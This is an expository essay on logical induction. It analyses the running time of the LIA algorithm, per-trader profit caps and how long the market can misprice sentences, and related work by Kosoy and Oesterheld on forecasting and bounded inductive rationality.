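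Fixing the members' time limit in advance can avoid superpolynomial running times. Filan and colleagues compare their priors with a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk. He considered sources whose probabilities a program can compute within a given polynomial time while reading only about c·log n bits of its code. There are only about n^c strings of that length, so all of them can be run in polynomial time. Vovk proved that a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on all these sources. But it may fail on sources that require a higher polynomial, and its user must choose the limit before seeing any data. S_Kt doesn't require this choice, and neither does logical induction, whose efficient traders each run in polynomial time but have no common limit.

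## How logical induction runs every efficient trader, and what one day costs

Most people would put the chance that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 at about one in ten. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses digits like this one to illustrate uncertainty about mathematics. The digit has a fixed value, but we lack the computing power to find it. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it gives every consequence of the axioms a probability of 1, however hard the proof is.

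*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for such probabilities and describes an algorithm, LIA, that meets it. Like a mixture of predictors, LIA runs a growing list of programs forever and never settles on one. But LIA's programs are traders that influence the probabilities by buying and selling in a market.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Every day, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.10 corresponds to a probability of 10%.

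Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters. If the market's prices are good, a true sentence has a high price long before it appears on the list.

On any given day, many sentences have been neither proved nor disproved, and some never will be. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in these sentences using plausible worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything proved so far true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". No plausible world makes both a sentence and its negation true, but a plausible world may make the 1,000th digit of π both a 3 and a 7 until the deductive process rules this out.

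A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day. It is efficient if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader's net worth in a world is the value of its shares there minus what it paid for them. A trader exploits the market if its net worth in plausible worlds never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market.

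Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the most the trader ever risks is the $4.50 it has spent by the end of day 9. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market, so these prices do not form a logical inductor.

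Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. In an example from the paper, a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at $0.20 each and ten of another at $0.30. The axioms settle neither sentence, but the deductive process proves that at least one is true. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A trader therefore doesn't have to predict anything, whereas every member of a mixture has to give a probability for the next bit. For example, if a sentence costs $0.30 and its negation costs $0.40, a trader can buy both for $0.70 and own shares worth $1 without knowing what the sentence is about.

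### Orders that depend on prices

The day's prices and the traders' orders depend on each other, so traders submit formulas instead of fixed orders, such as "buy 4·(0.9 − p) shares", where p is today's price and a negative number means selling. Formulas may contain today's and earlier prices, fractions, sums, products, maxima, and the expression 1/max(1, x). All such formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

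Without this restriction, a trader could profit on some sentences whatever their price. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. A trader who could buy one share whenever the price is below $0.50 and sell one otherwise would always profit, because χ is true in the first case and false in the second. A trader using a continuous formula to buy at low prices and sell at high ones must trade zero shares at some price in between. Traders can still approximate a sudden switch, for example by moving steadily from buying one share at $0.49 to selling one at $0.50.

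Formulas also save computing time, because LIA runs each trader only once a day and can then evaluate the trader's formula at as many candidate prices as necessary.

### Listing the efficient traders

LIA needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can pick them out from the list of all programs. Whether a program always stays within a polynomial time limit is undecidable, for much the same reason as whether it halts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a standard trick and list every pair of a Turing machine and a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. On day n, trader k's machine runs for at most f(n) steps, where f is the polynomial paired with it. If the machine halts in time with a valid formula, that formula is the trader's strategy for the day. Otherwise, the trader does nothing.

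Every pair on the list is an efficient trader, because the clock stops any machine that takes too long. The list includes every efficient trader, because each one's program appears with a polynomial large enough for it. For example, a program that takes 5n² + 10 steps on day n never trades if its clock is n, because it always runs out of time. With the clock n³, it misses the first five days and then trades as intended, and with the clock 5n² + 10, it trades from the start.

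Trader k makes no trades before day k, so LIA runs only n traders on day n. This resembles the gradual form of dovetailing, which adds one program per round, except that each trader runs for its full time limit every day instead of for one step. The late start can't stop a trader from exploiting the market, because it misses only finitely many trades, which changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount.

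### Combining the traders into one

LIA adds up the traders' orders and treats the sum as a single large trader, TradingFirm. One trader with unlimited losses could cancel the profits of all the others, so each trader has a loss limit of b dollars. A subroutine called Budgeter scales down any order that could take the trader's net worth below −b in some plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader must risk, so every trader takes part once for each limit b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

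TradingFirm gives the copy of trader k with limit b the weight 2^(-k-b). The weights of all copies of trader k add up to 2^(-k), so this is position weighting. The weighted sum of the copies' trades has infinitely many terms, but LIA can compute it because a trader can have traded only a finite number of shares by any given day, and a limit above that number has no effect. All copies of a trader with such limits submit the same formula, so LIA can add them in one step.

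If any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too. Suppose trader k exploits it without ever losing as much as b dollars. TradingFirm contains this trader with weight 2^(-k-b). The other copies together can lose at most $2, the sum of b·2^(-k-b) over all k and b. TradingFirm's net worth therefore also rises without limit, though more slowly, and never falls below a fixed amount.

It is therefore enough to find prices that TradingFirm can't exploit. As Oscar Cunningham points out in a comment on Yuan's post, TradingFirm is not itself an efficient trader. But it is computable, which is all LIA requires.

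### Finding the day's prices

A subroutine called MarketMaker sets the prices. It works against any trader that submits continuous formulas, efficient or not. Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that suitable prices exist. They define a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the trader would buy at the current prices. If the result is above 1 or below 0, the rule replaces it with 1 or 0. With s sentences, the possible prices form an s-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every such map leaves at least one point unmoved.

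At a fixed point, the trader can't make money. If it buys a sentence there, the price must already be 1, because otherwise the rule would raise it, and a share is never worth more than $1. If it sells a sentence, the price must be 0, so it receives nothing for the share. It doesn't trade sentences priced between 0 and 1.

Here is a small example with one sentence and two traders. Trader 1 offers to buy 4·(0.9 − p) shares and trader 2 offers to buy 4·(0.2 − p). These orders are too small for the loss limits to matter, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. TradingFirm's order is then

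2·(0.9 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 2 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 2/3. This is the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2, the prices at which each trader would stop trading, with twice as much weight on the first. At this price, trader 1 buys about 0.93 shares and trader 2 sells about 1.87. If the sentence turns out to be true, trader 1 gains about $0.31 and trader 2 loses about $0.62. With their weights, the two amounts cancel.

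Exact fixed points can be irrational. For example, an order for 0.5 − p² shares is zero only when p is the square root of 0.5. MarketMaker therefore looks for fractional prices at which TradingFirm gains at most 2^(-n) dollars on day n in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, TradingFirm never makes more than $1 in total. It does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either, and LIA's prices form a logical inductor. Individual traders can still make a profit, up to a cap that depends on k and b.

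### Counting one day's work

In universal search, a program's weight is its share of the machine's time, but in LIA a trader's weight is its share of TradingFirm's orders and does not affect its speed. A trader with a weight of 2^(-100) can run for its full time limit, just like one with a weight of 1/4. Running all the traders therefore takes at most the sum of their time limits, with no factor of 2^k. If all 20 traders on day 20 have a time limit of n³ steps, the total is at most 160,000 steps, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

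Finding the prices takes far longer. MarketMaker, as described in the paper, tests all possible price tables one by one until one works. Each table lists finitely many sentences and gives each a fraction as its price. To test a table, MarketMaker evaluates TradingFirm's order at those prices and works out the gain for every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false.

Suppose the traders trade 20 sentences, and consider only prices in steps of $0.01. There are 101 possible prices for each sentence.

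| Work on day 20 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running 20 traders with the clock n³ | at most 160,000 steps |
| Ways to label 20 sentences true or false | 1,048,576 |
| Price tables in steps of $0.01 | 1.2·10^40 |
| Labellings to check over all tables | 1.3·10^46 |

At a billion checks a second, checking the whole list would take about 4·10^29 years. With 100 sentences instead of 20, there would be about 10^200 tables.

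Steps of $0.01 are also too coarse after the first few days. In the example with two traders, the closest price to 2/3 on that grid is $0.67. TradingFirm then sells 0.01 shares and gains $0.0067 if the sentence is false. This is below the day 7 limit of 2^(-7), or $0.0078, but above the day 8 limit of $0.0039. MarketMaker's list also contains the fraction 2/3, so it can solve this case exactly. When the fixed point is irrational, MarketMaker can only approximate it, and the permitted error halves every day. A grid with steps of about 2^(-n) has roughly 2^(n·s) tables for s sentences, or about 10^120 on day 20 with 20 sentences.

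### Which parts could be faster

A test has to check only one of the million labellings per table, which takes 20 steps instead of a million. MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's gain in every world, including inconsistent ones, so it is enough to check the world where TradingFirm gains most, in which everything it buys is true and everything it sells is false.

Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it checks only plausible worlds. Suppose a trader with a limit of $1 and no earlier trades offers to sell four shares of a logical formula at $0.50 each. If the formula is true in some plausible world, the trader could lose $2, so Budgeter must halve the order. If no values of its variables can make the formula true, the trader can't lose anything and Budgeter leaves the order unchanged. Finding the correct order size therefore means determining whether the formula is satisfiable, which no polynomial-time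 method can do for all formulas if P ≠ NP.

The paper's method examines every way of labelling the sentences the trader has ever traded as true or false, and keeps the labellings that fit a plausible world. If a trader has bought one new sentence a day, there are up to 2^100 labellings to examine on day 100.

The number of copies of each trader can also become very large. On day 20, a trader's formula can easily contain a number such as 10^19, so the trader may order that many shares. Loss limits stop mattering only when they exceed the largest possible holdings, so in that case TradingFirm as written adds up more than 10^19 copies of every trader.

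A price search can be fast for a single sentence. If TradingFirm buys at $0 and sells at $1, the search can try $0.50, keep the half of the range in which the order changes from buying to selling, and repeat. Twenty evaluations narrow the price to within a millionth of a dollar. This doesn't work for 20 sentences at once, because changing one price can change the orders for all the others.

MarketMaker's task is as hard as finding approximate fixed points in general. For any map F from the cube to itself that uses only the operations permitted in formulas, a trader can order F_i(p) − p_i shares of each sentence i, where p_i is the sentence's price and F_i(p) is the price F would move it to. If F would raise the price by d, the trader buys d shares at a price of at most 1 − d, and gains at least d² if the sentence is true. Likewise, if F would lower the price by d, the trader gains at least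 d² if the sentence is false. If the trader's total gain is at most 2^(-n) in every world, F changes no price by more than 2^(-n/2), so MarketMaker has found an approximate fixed point of F.

This general problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. TradingFirm's orders may be easier to handle than the worst case, but MarketMaker's guarantee covers every continuous strategy.

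### Why LIA has no definite running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the fractions. Their proof works for any computable order that eventually includes every trader and every fraction.

The order of the traders determines which clocks are running on a given day. Suppose the clocks are n, n², n³ and so on, and the list goes diagonally through the pairs of mach ​ines and clocks: (machine 1, n), (machine 1, n²), (machine 2, n), and so on. The first 100 pairs then include machine 1 with the clock n^13, which allows 10^26 steps on day 100. If the list instead introduces the clock n^j only from position 2^(2^j), no trader on day 100 has a clock above n², so all 100 traders together take at most a million steps. Both lists contain the same traders, and both produce a logical inductor.

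The order of the fractions matters in the same way. If the list starts with the smallest denominators, 2/3 is among the first five prices. If it starts with every price that has two, three or four decimal places, none of those equals 2/3, and on a late enough day none is close enough.

The deductive process also adds computation, because Budgeter uses the theorems proved so far. Finding all theorems with a proof of at most 20 characters by brute force, in an alphabet of 50 characters, requires checking about 10^34 strings. A program that searches for proofs continuously and publishes on day n whatever it has found within n steps would require much less computation. It would still publish every theorem eventually, so the criterion can be applied to it too.

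LIA's running time exceeds every polynomial, whatever order the traders are listed in. For any power d, the list contains a machine that never halts, paired with the clock n^(d+1). From the day this trader joins, LIA spends n^(d+1) steps on it on each day n. The paper calls the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" and says they are not intended for practical use.

### Why no logical inductor runs in polynomial time

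A better algorithm could avoid some of this work, but no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. This holds for consistent theories that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, provided the deductive process eventually outputs all their theorems. The argument below uses results from *Logical Induction* but does not follow a published proof, so it needs more careful checking than the paper's theorems.

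Suppose a logical inductor could compute the price of any short sentence on day n in time polynomial in n. For each day n, let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below $0.50. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences provides such a χ_n, and a program can write it down quickly. An efficient trader could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the inductor's own algorithm to compute today's price of χ_n.
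2. If the price is below $0.50, χ_n is true, so buy one share. Otherwise χ_n is false, so sell one share.
3. Make no further trades until the deductive process has settled χ_n.

The trader gains at least $0.50 on every trade, because each share it buys for less than $0.50 ends up worth $1, and each share it sells for $0.50 or more ends up worth nothing. It has only one open trade at a time and can lose at most $0.50 on it. The deductive process eventually settles every χ_n, because the price is computed by a program that halts, and the theory can prove what the program outputs. To detect when a χ_n has been settled, the trader can rerun the deductive process from the beginning each day for a limited number of steps. It may detect some proofs late, but it eventually detects them all. Its profit therefore grows without limit while its risk stays bounded, so it exploits the market, which contradicts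 the criterion.

The restriction to continuous formulas does not prevent this. The trader computes the price before it submits its formula, so the formula is just a constant, "buy one share" or "sell one share", and constants are continuous.

The result also follows from the paper's provability induction theorem. If a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For a sequence of disprovable sentences, the price approaches $0. If prices were computable in polynomial time, a program could sort the sentences χ_n into true and false ones. At least one group would be infinite, and either case leads to a contradiction. If infinitely many are true, their prices must approach $1, but each is below $0.50 by definition. If infinitely many are false, their prices must approach $0, but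 each is at least $0.50.

LIA avoids the contradiction because it takes more than polynomial time, so no trader on its list can compute its prices in advance. Traders can respond to the price of χ_n only through continuous formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches $0.50, or $0.80 if the threshold in the sentence is $0.80 instead. The price gets so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it is above or below.

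The argument resembles Putnam's, in which a program outperforms a predictor by running it first. It needs no unproven assumption about complexity, so logical inductors take more than polynomial time even if P = NP. They take this long because they must withstand every polynomial-time trader. If traders were limited to about n² steps, the same argument would rule out only inductors that compute prices about that quickly.

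The argument does not prove that the time must be exponential, since it is consistent with, for example, an inductor that needs n^(log n) steps on day n. On day 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.

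## How long the market takes to learn what a trader knows

Even if LIA could compute each day's prices instantly, it would need many days before those prices reflected what a particular trader knows. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader that follows a correct pattern from day 1 may earn a great deal of money over a very long time before the prices reflect that pattern. In LIA, a trader's weight limits how much it can earn, and one can use this limit to calculate how many days the prices can stay wrong.

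### The profit cap

A limit on each trader's profit can be calculated from three facts in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof, though they do not state one. Suppose trader k never loses as much as b dollars in any plausible world.

1. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total in any world.
2. With their weights, all the copies of all the traders can lose at most $2 together.
3. From day k on, the copy of trader k with limit b makes exactly the trades that trader k would make, because Budgeter never has to scale them down.

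TradingFirm's gain is the weighted profit of this copy plus the weighted profits of all the others. In every plausible world, this gives

2^(-k-b) · (profit of trader k) − 2 < 1,

profit of trader k < 3·2^(k+b).

We can also think of the weights as starting money. All the copies together start with $2, and MarketMaker's rounding errors add less than $1, so no copy can own more than $3. The copy of trader k with a limit of $1 starts with 2^(-k-1) dollars, so it can multiply this by at most 3·2^(k+1).

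For a loss limit of $1, the cap is $12 for trader 1, $6,144 for trader 10 and about $7.6·10^30 for trader 100. The copies of trader k with higher limits make the same trades, so including their weights would halve the cap.

### Fixed and growing stakes

Suppose trader k's program writes out one true sentence a day, and the deductive process proves each sentence the next day. Suppose also that the market prices each sentence at $0.90 or less on the day it is written out. If the trader buys one share a day, it gains at least $0.10 each time and never risks more than $0.90 on an unproved sentence, so its loss limit is $1. The cap then allows at most 30·2^(k+1) such days. For k = 100, this is about 7.6·10^31 days.

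The same trader can do far better by increasing its stakes as it earns. Suppose it starts with $1 and always buys half as many shares as it has dollars. With $1 it buys half a share, and with $100 it buys 50. At $0.90 or less, each purchase increases its wealth by at least 5%. After m purchases it has at least 1.05^m dollars, and this must stay below 3·2^(k+1), so

m < (ln 3 + (k + 1)·ln 2) / ln 1.05.

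For k = 100, the limit is about 1,460 days.

| Position k | Profit cap | Days at one share a day | Days with growing stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 | 51 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 | 179 |
| 20 | $6.3 million | 63 million | 321 |
| 100 | $7.6·10^30 | 7.6·10^31 | 1,457 |

Each further position on the list doubles the number of days the market needs when stakes are fixed, but adds only about 14 days when they grow. With fixed stakes, the delay therefore grows roughly like the overhead factor of universal search, which is one over the weight, while with growing stakes it grows roughly like the extra loss of a mixture of predictors, which is at most the logarithm of one over the weight.

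How long a wrong price can last also depends on the size of the error. With growing stakes and k = 100, a price of $0.50 can last for about 319 days, and a price of $0.99 for about 14,260 days.

Larger stakes are safe only if the trader pays for them out of profits it already has. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. But each batch risks more than all the earlier ones earned, so the trader's possible losses have no limit, and it does not exploit the market.

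### Why fixed stakes can take that long

The cap is only an upper limit, but a market with two traders comes close to it. Trader 1 orders 4·(0.2 − p) shares of each day's true sentence, where p is the price, so it sells whenever the price is above $0.20. Trader k orders one share every day. All the copies of trader 1 together have a weight of 1/2, and those of trader k have a weight of 2^(-k). Apart from MarketMaker's rounding, the orders balance at

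p = 0.2 + 2^(-k)/2.

For k = 10, the price is $0.2005. Trader 1 is wrong every day, but it loses money very slowly because it sells only enough to fill trader 10's tiny order. After weighting, trader 1's copies can lose a total of $1, and they lose about 0.8·2^(-k) dollars a day. The price therefore stays near $0.20 for about 1.25·2^k days, which is 1,280 days for k = 10 and 1.6·10^30 days for k = 100.

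If trader k lets its stakes grow instead, it gains 40% a day at this price. Trader 1 runs out of money after about 21 days when k = 10, and after about 206 days when k = 100.

LIA's list contains both versions of trader k, since both are efficient. The market therefore learns the pattern at least as fast as the better version's cap requires. But the version with growing stakes has a longer program, and on a list ordered by length, ten more bits put it about a thousand times further down. If the simple version is at position 100 and the other at position 100,000, the limit is about 1.4 million days, still far below 7.6·10^31.

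### What the day counts assume

The most important assumption is that proofs arrive promptly. Suppose the deductive process proves the sentence from day n only on day 2n. A trader that waits for each proof before it buys again can then buy on days 100, 200, 400 and so on. The 1,457 purchases that the cap allows would last until about day 10^440. Buying on the days in between doesn't help much, because the trader's money stays tied up until the proofs arrive, unless the price rises and the trader can sell sooner.

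The restriction to continuous formulas does not hurt the trader here. It can reduce its order steadily as the price rises from $0.90 to $0.91, and it still makes a profit on every share of a true sentence that it buys for less than $1.

A trader with growing stakes also needs to take into account its own position, k, in LIA's listing of traders. LIA ignores trader k's orders before day k. If the trader counts profits from those orders in its wealth, it stakes money it doesn't have, and its copy with the $1 limit can fall below the limit and stop trading for good. It must therefore start its account on day k. Its program can find k by running LIA's listing until it finds itself, because Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own text. A trader that buys one share a day doesn't have this problem.

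A trader can profit without proving anything. Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to show that every price settles in the long run. It buys a sentence when the price is low and sells it when the price is high, always holding between zero and one share. If the price keeps moving between $0.40 and $0.60, the trader earns $0.20 on every round trip, whether the sentence is true, false or undecidable. If its stakes grow with its wealth, it earns 10% of that wealth each time, so at position 100 the cap allows about 746 round trips but doesn't limit how long each one takes.

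### Weights and program length

LIA's position weights penalise long programs heavily, as universal search does. Suppose a trader's program, including its time limit, is 20 bits long and the trader is at position 2^20, or 1,048,576. If its stakes grow, the market can misprice the sentences it trades for about 14.9 million days after it joins. If its stake is fixed at one share, the number of days has more than 300,000 digits.

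Other weights work just as well in the proof. TradingFirm needs only a computable sum and a limit on the copies' total losses, and any weights that add up to at most 1 over the traders keep these losses at $2 or less. The profit cap is then 3·2^b divided by the trader's weight. For the same 20-bit trader, with growing stakes and a price of $0.90:

| Weight of the trader | Mispriced days after it joins |
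|---|---|
| 2^(-k), by position | 14.9 million |
| 0.6/k², by position | 615 |
| 2^(-l), by length in a prefix code | 321 |

Length weighting also makes the choice of programming language much less important than it is in universal search. If an interpreter adds 100 bits to every trader's program, each trader needs at most about 1,420 more days with growing stakes. The same interpreter could make universal search 10^30 times slower.

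The counts in the table start only when the trader joins. LIA adds one trader a day, so this trader would not place an order in the first million days, whatever its weight. To admit it on day 20, along with every other trader of up to 20 bits, LIA would have to run about two million traders that day.

No choice of weights can give all traders the same cap, because a trader's program can contain facts that the market hasn't had time to compute. For example, suppose the market can't yet work out nine digits of π and prices each of the billion possibilities at a billionth of a dollar. A trader whose program contains the right nine digits multiplies its stake by a billion once the deductive process computes them. There are always later digits that the market hasn't reached, so traders' gains never all stay small from some day onward. However, the nine digits add about 30 bits to the program,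 so length weighting lowers the trader's weight by a factor of about a billion, which cancels its advantage.

### Dominant forecasting

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies logical induction to sequences of observations instead of mathematical sentences. Before each observation, a forecaster gives a probability distribution over the whole future of the sequence, and gamblers bet against that forecast. A gambler earns what its bet pays on the actual sequence, minus the bet's expected value under the forecast. The forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler can't make an unlimited profit without risking unlimited debt.

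Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all. The proof combines the gamblers the way LIA combines its traders. It uses an exact fixed point, so there are no rounding errors, but Kosoy doesn't account for the computation needed to find it.

The weights in this proof shrink much more slowly than LIA's. If one numbers the gamblers from 1, gambler k has a weight of 1/k², and its copy with a limit of b dollars has a further factor of 1/b³. All the copies together can then lose at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71. If each gambler's account starts on the day it joins, its profit is at most

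2.71·k²·b³.

Kosoy does not state this cap, but it can be calculated from the weights in the same way as LIA's. For the hundredth gambler with a $1 limit, the cap is about $27,000, compared with $7.6·10^30 in LIA. A gambler making $0.10 a day could profit for about 270,000 days before reaching the cap, or for about 209 days with growing stakes.

Kosoy uses these gamblers to learn patterns that describe only part of the data. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the others may be anything, even bits chosen by an adversary. Like a trader in LIA, a gambler can bet on the repeated bits and ignore the rest. Kosoy calls such a pattern an incomplete model and defines it as a set of probability distributions. Kosoy proves that if the data fit any pattern on a countable list, the forecasts converge to that pattern with probability 1.

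Bets are also easier to settle promptly in forecasting. The next observation settles a bet on the next bit, whereas a mathematical sentence may take arbitrarily long to prove. For bets about the distant future, Kosoy's gamblers place a new bet only when the possible outcomes of their earlier bets differ by at most 1 in total. The theorem still doesn't specify how quickly the forecasts converge.

### Why no one can compute a deadline

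The profit cap limits how many days LIA can misprice a trader's sentences, but not when those days occur. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every sentence, a day after which its price will be above $0.99 if it is a theorem, however late those days are.

For any logical inductor with computable prices, over a theory strong enough to describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, no program can take any sentence φ and margin ε and always output a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.

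The proof needs the fact that the price of a sentence that is not a theorem cannot approach $1. If it did, a trader could sell a share once the price passed $0.50, another once it passed $0.75, another once it passed $0.875, and so on. If the sentence is true, the trader loses at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. But the deductive process never proves the sentence, so there is always a plausible world in which it is false. In that world, the trader keeps at least $0.50 from every sale, and its profit grows without limit. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which the criterion forbids.

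Now suppose that some program does compute f. Then the following procedure could determine whether any given sentence φ is a theorem. It runs two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "theorem".
2. Look for a whole number m and a day n later than f(φ, 1/m) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/m. If they turn up, answer "not a theorem".

If φ is a theorem, it has a proof, so search 1 succeeds. Search 2 can't succeed, because after day f(φ, 1/m) the price is always above 1 − 1/m. If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, so search 1 can't succeed. Its price settles below $1, so for a large enough m it eventually stays below 1 − 1/m, and search 2 succeeds. The procedure therefore always halts with the correct answer. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory, so no program computes f. If the theory proves only true statements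 about whether programs halt, a program that could decide its theorems could also solve the halting problem.

This result applies to every logical inductor with computable prices, so giving short programs more weight does not make f computable. It holds because some short theorems have extremely long proofs, and no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its proof can be. The profit cap relies on proofs arriving promptly. When they do, the weights determine how many days the market can be wrong.

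The price LIA gives a sentence can be far from $1 even after the deductive process has proved the sentence. A trader on the list might do nothing until day 10^12 and then start selling proven theorems at $0.20. It would lose money on every sale, but it could push the theorems' prices down until it reached its loss limits.

### The dispute over finite time

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to be of much interest. It rules out unlimited profits but does not specify how soon the market must stop a trader from making money. LIA includes only finitely many traders on any given day, so the traders responsible for a desirable property may not have started trading yet.

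Nostalgebraist compared this to finding a root of a function, a point where it equals zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the function to get closer to a root at each step. One can also try the rational numbers one by one in an arbitrary order, which eventually produces numbers as close to the root as desired. That method technically succeeds too, but nobody would use it.

This is correct as a criticism of the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Any trader that exploits the changed market can be rewritten to exploit the original one, with the changed prices stored in its program, since the trades on those days affect its profit by only a finite amount. A market could therefore price every sentence at $0.50 for the first 10^100 days, follow LIA after that, and still be a logical inductor. The criterion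 does not constrain a market's prices on any particular day.

In reply, Kosoy pointed out that no method can learn every pattern by the same date. If two models make identical predictions for the first million days, data from those days can't distinguish between them. Bayesian inference has the same limitation, since the time it takes to learn a model depends on the model's prior probability. Kosoy also rejected the comparison with root-finding, because a list of all rational numbers obviously contains good approximations to a root, whereas it was not obvious that any computable market could withstand every efficient trader.

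This rules out a single deadline for all traders, but not a limit that depends on the trader. Kosoy noted that the construction provides such a limit, which bounds the number of mistakes in terms of the prior but does not bound when they happen. Another participant made the same point about LIA, where a trader's starting wealth determines how much it can multiply its money. The profit cap above is a bound of this kind, and it answers the objection that nothing is known about LIA at finite times. However, the cap comes from LIA's construction, and other logical inductors need not have it.

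The two sides also disagreed about how much the order of the traders matters. Kosoy suggested listing simple traders first, because simple patterns are more likely to be useful. Nostalgebraist replied that any good performance would then come from the ordering and not from the criterion. The figures for the 20-bit trader support this reply, since the limit ranges from 321 days to 14.9 million days across the three sets of weights even though the criterion is the same. None of these proofs establishes whether short programs capture the patterns that matter in mathematics.

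Nostalgebraist also pointed out that LIA could stop adding traders after some enormous number N. The market would lose its guarantee against all efficient traders, but because trader k joins on day k, prices would be exactly the same for the first N days, which is longer than anyone will live. Kosoy replied that the market would still dominate the first N traders. Both are right, and each of those traders would keep the same profit cap. These caps are therefore the useful guarantees for anyone who uses the market during those N days, and they don't depend on the list of traders being infinite.

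## Exchanging running time for delay

A trader's profit cap limits how long LIA can misprice sentences after the trader joins, but the trader has no effect on prices before then. The admission schedule sets the day on which each program on the list starts to run. A market that admits programs sooner has to run more of them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues expected some trade-off between a logical inductor's running time and how quickly its prices settle, but left quantifying it as an open problem.

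### When each program joins

LIA admits one trader a day. If it lists the bit strings from shortest to longest, the l-bit strings are at positions 2^l − 1 to 2^(l+1) − 2, so it takes at least about 2^l days to admit an l-bit trader. *Market Logic I* informally describes a similar market in which the number of traders also grows over time.

A market could instead admit every program of up to n bits on day n. An l-bit trader then waits only l days, but the market has to run 2^(n+1) − 2 traders on day n:

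| Program length | Wait at one trader a day | Wait if day n admits all programs of up to n bits | Traders running on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | at least 1,023 days | 10 days | 2,046 |
| 20 bits | at least 1,048,575 days (2,900 years) | 20 days | 2,097,150 |
| 40 bits | at least 1.1·10^12 days (3 billion years) | 40 days | 2.2·10^12 |

Under any schedule that follows this list, 2,097,150 traders are running when the last 20-bit trader joins. The schedule determines only the day this happens. For example, if n² traders run on day n, the last one joins on day 1,449.

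Adding one trader a day takes more total computation than the faster schedule. By the time the last 20-bit trader joins, the market has computed about 2.2·10^12 daily strategies on the slower schedule and about 4.2 million on the faster one. Each strategy also takes less time on the faster schedule, because it runs on earlier days and the traders' time limits grow with the number of the day. But the faster schedule soon becomes impossible to continue. With length weighting, growing stakes and a price of $0.90, a 20-bit trader's sentences can be mispriced on at most 321 days after it joins. If those days came one after another, they would end on day 341, when the market would have to run about 9·10^102 traders.

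Weighting programs by length does not shorten the wait. In universal search, a program's weight determines when it starts, because a program with a 2^(-l) share of the time gets its first step only after the search has run for about 2^l steps. In LIA, a trader's weight affects neither when it joins nor how long it runs each day. Moving a program to the front of the list starts it sooner but delays others.

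### An auction among hypotheses

The cleanest theorem about this exchange concerns decisions instead of prices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a new set of options in every round. The agent picks one, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward.

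Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must justify rejecting it with tests. When the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendations in these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

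An auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each round it bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 therefore loses money whenever it wins with a bid above 0.5, and soon it can't outbid the others.

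Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, so that even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. Every hypothesis must receive an infinite total over all rounds, but the average amount paid out per round must go to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total is then infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Apart from rewards, allowances are the only money entering the auction, so the agent's total overestimate can never exceed the sum of the allowances. After a million rounds this sum is at most about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

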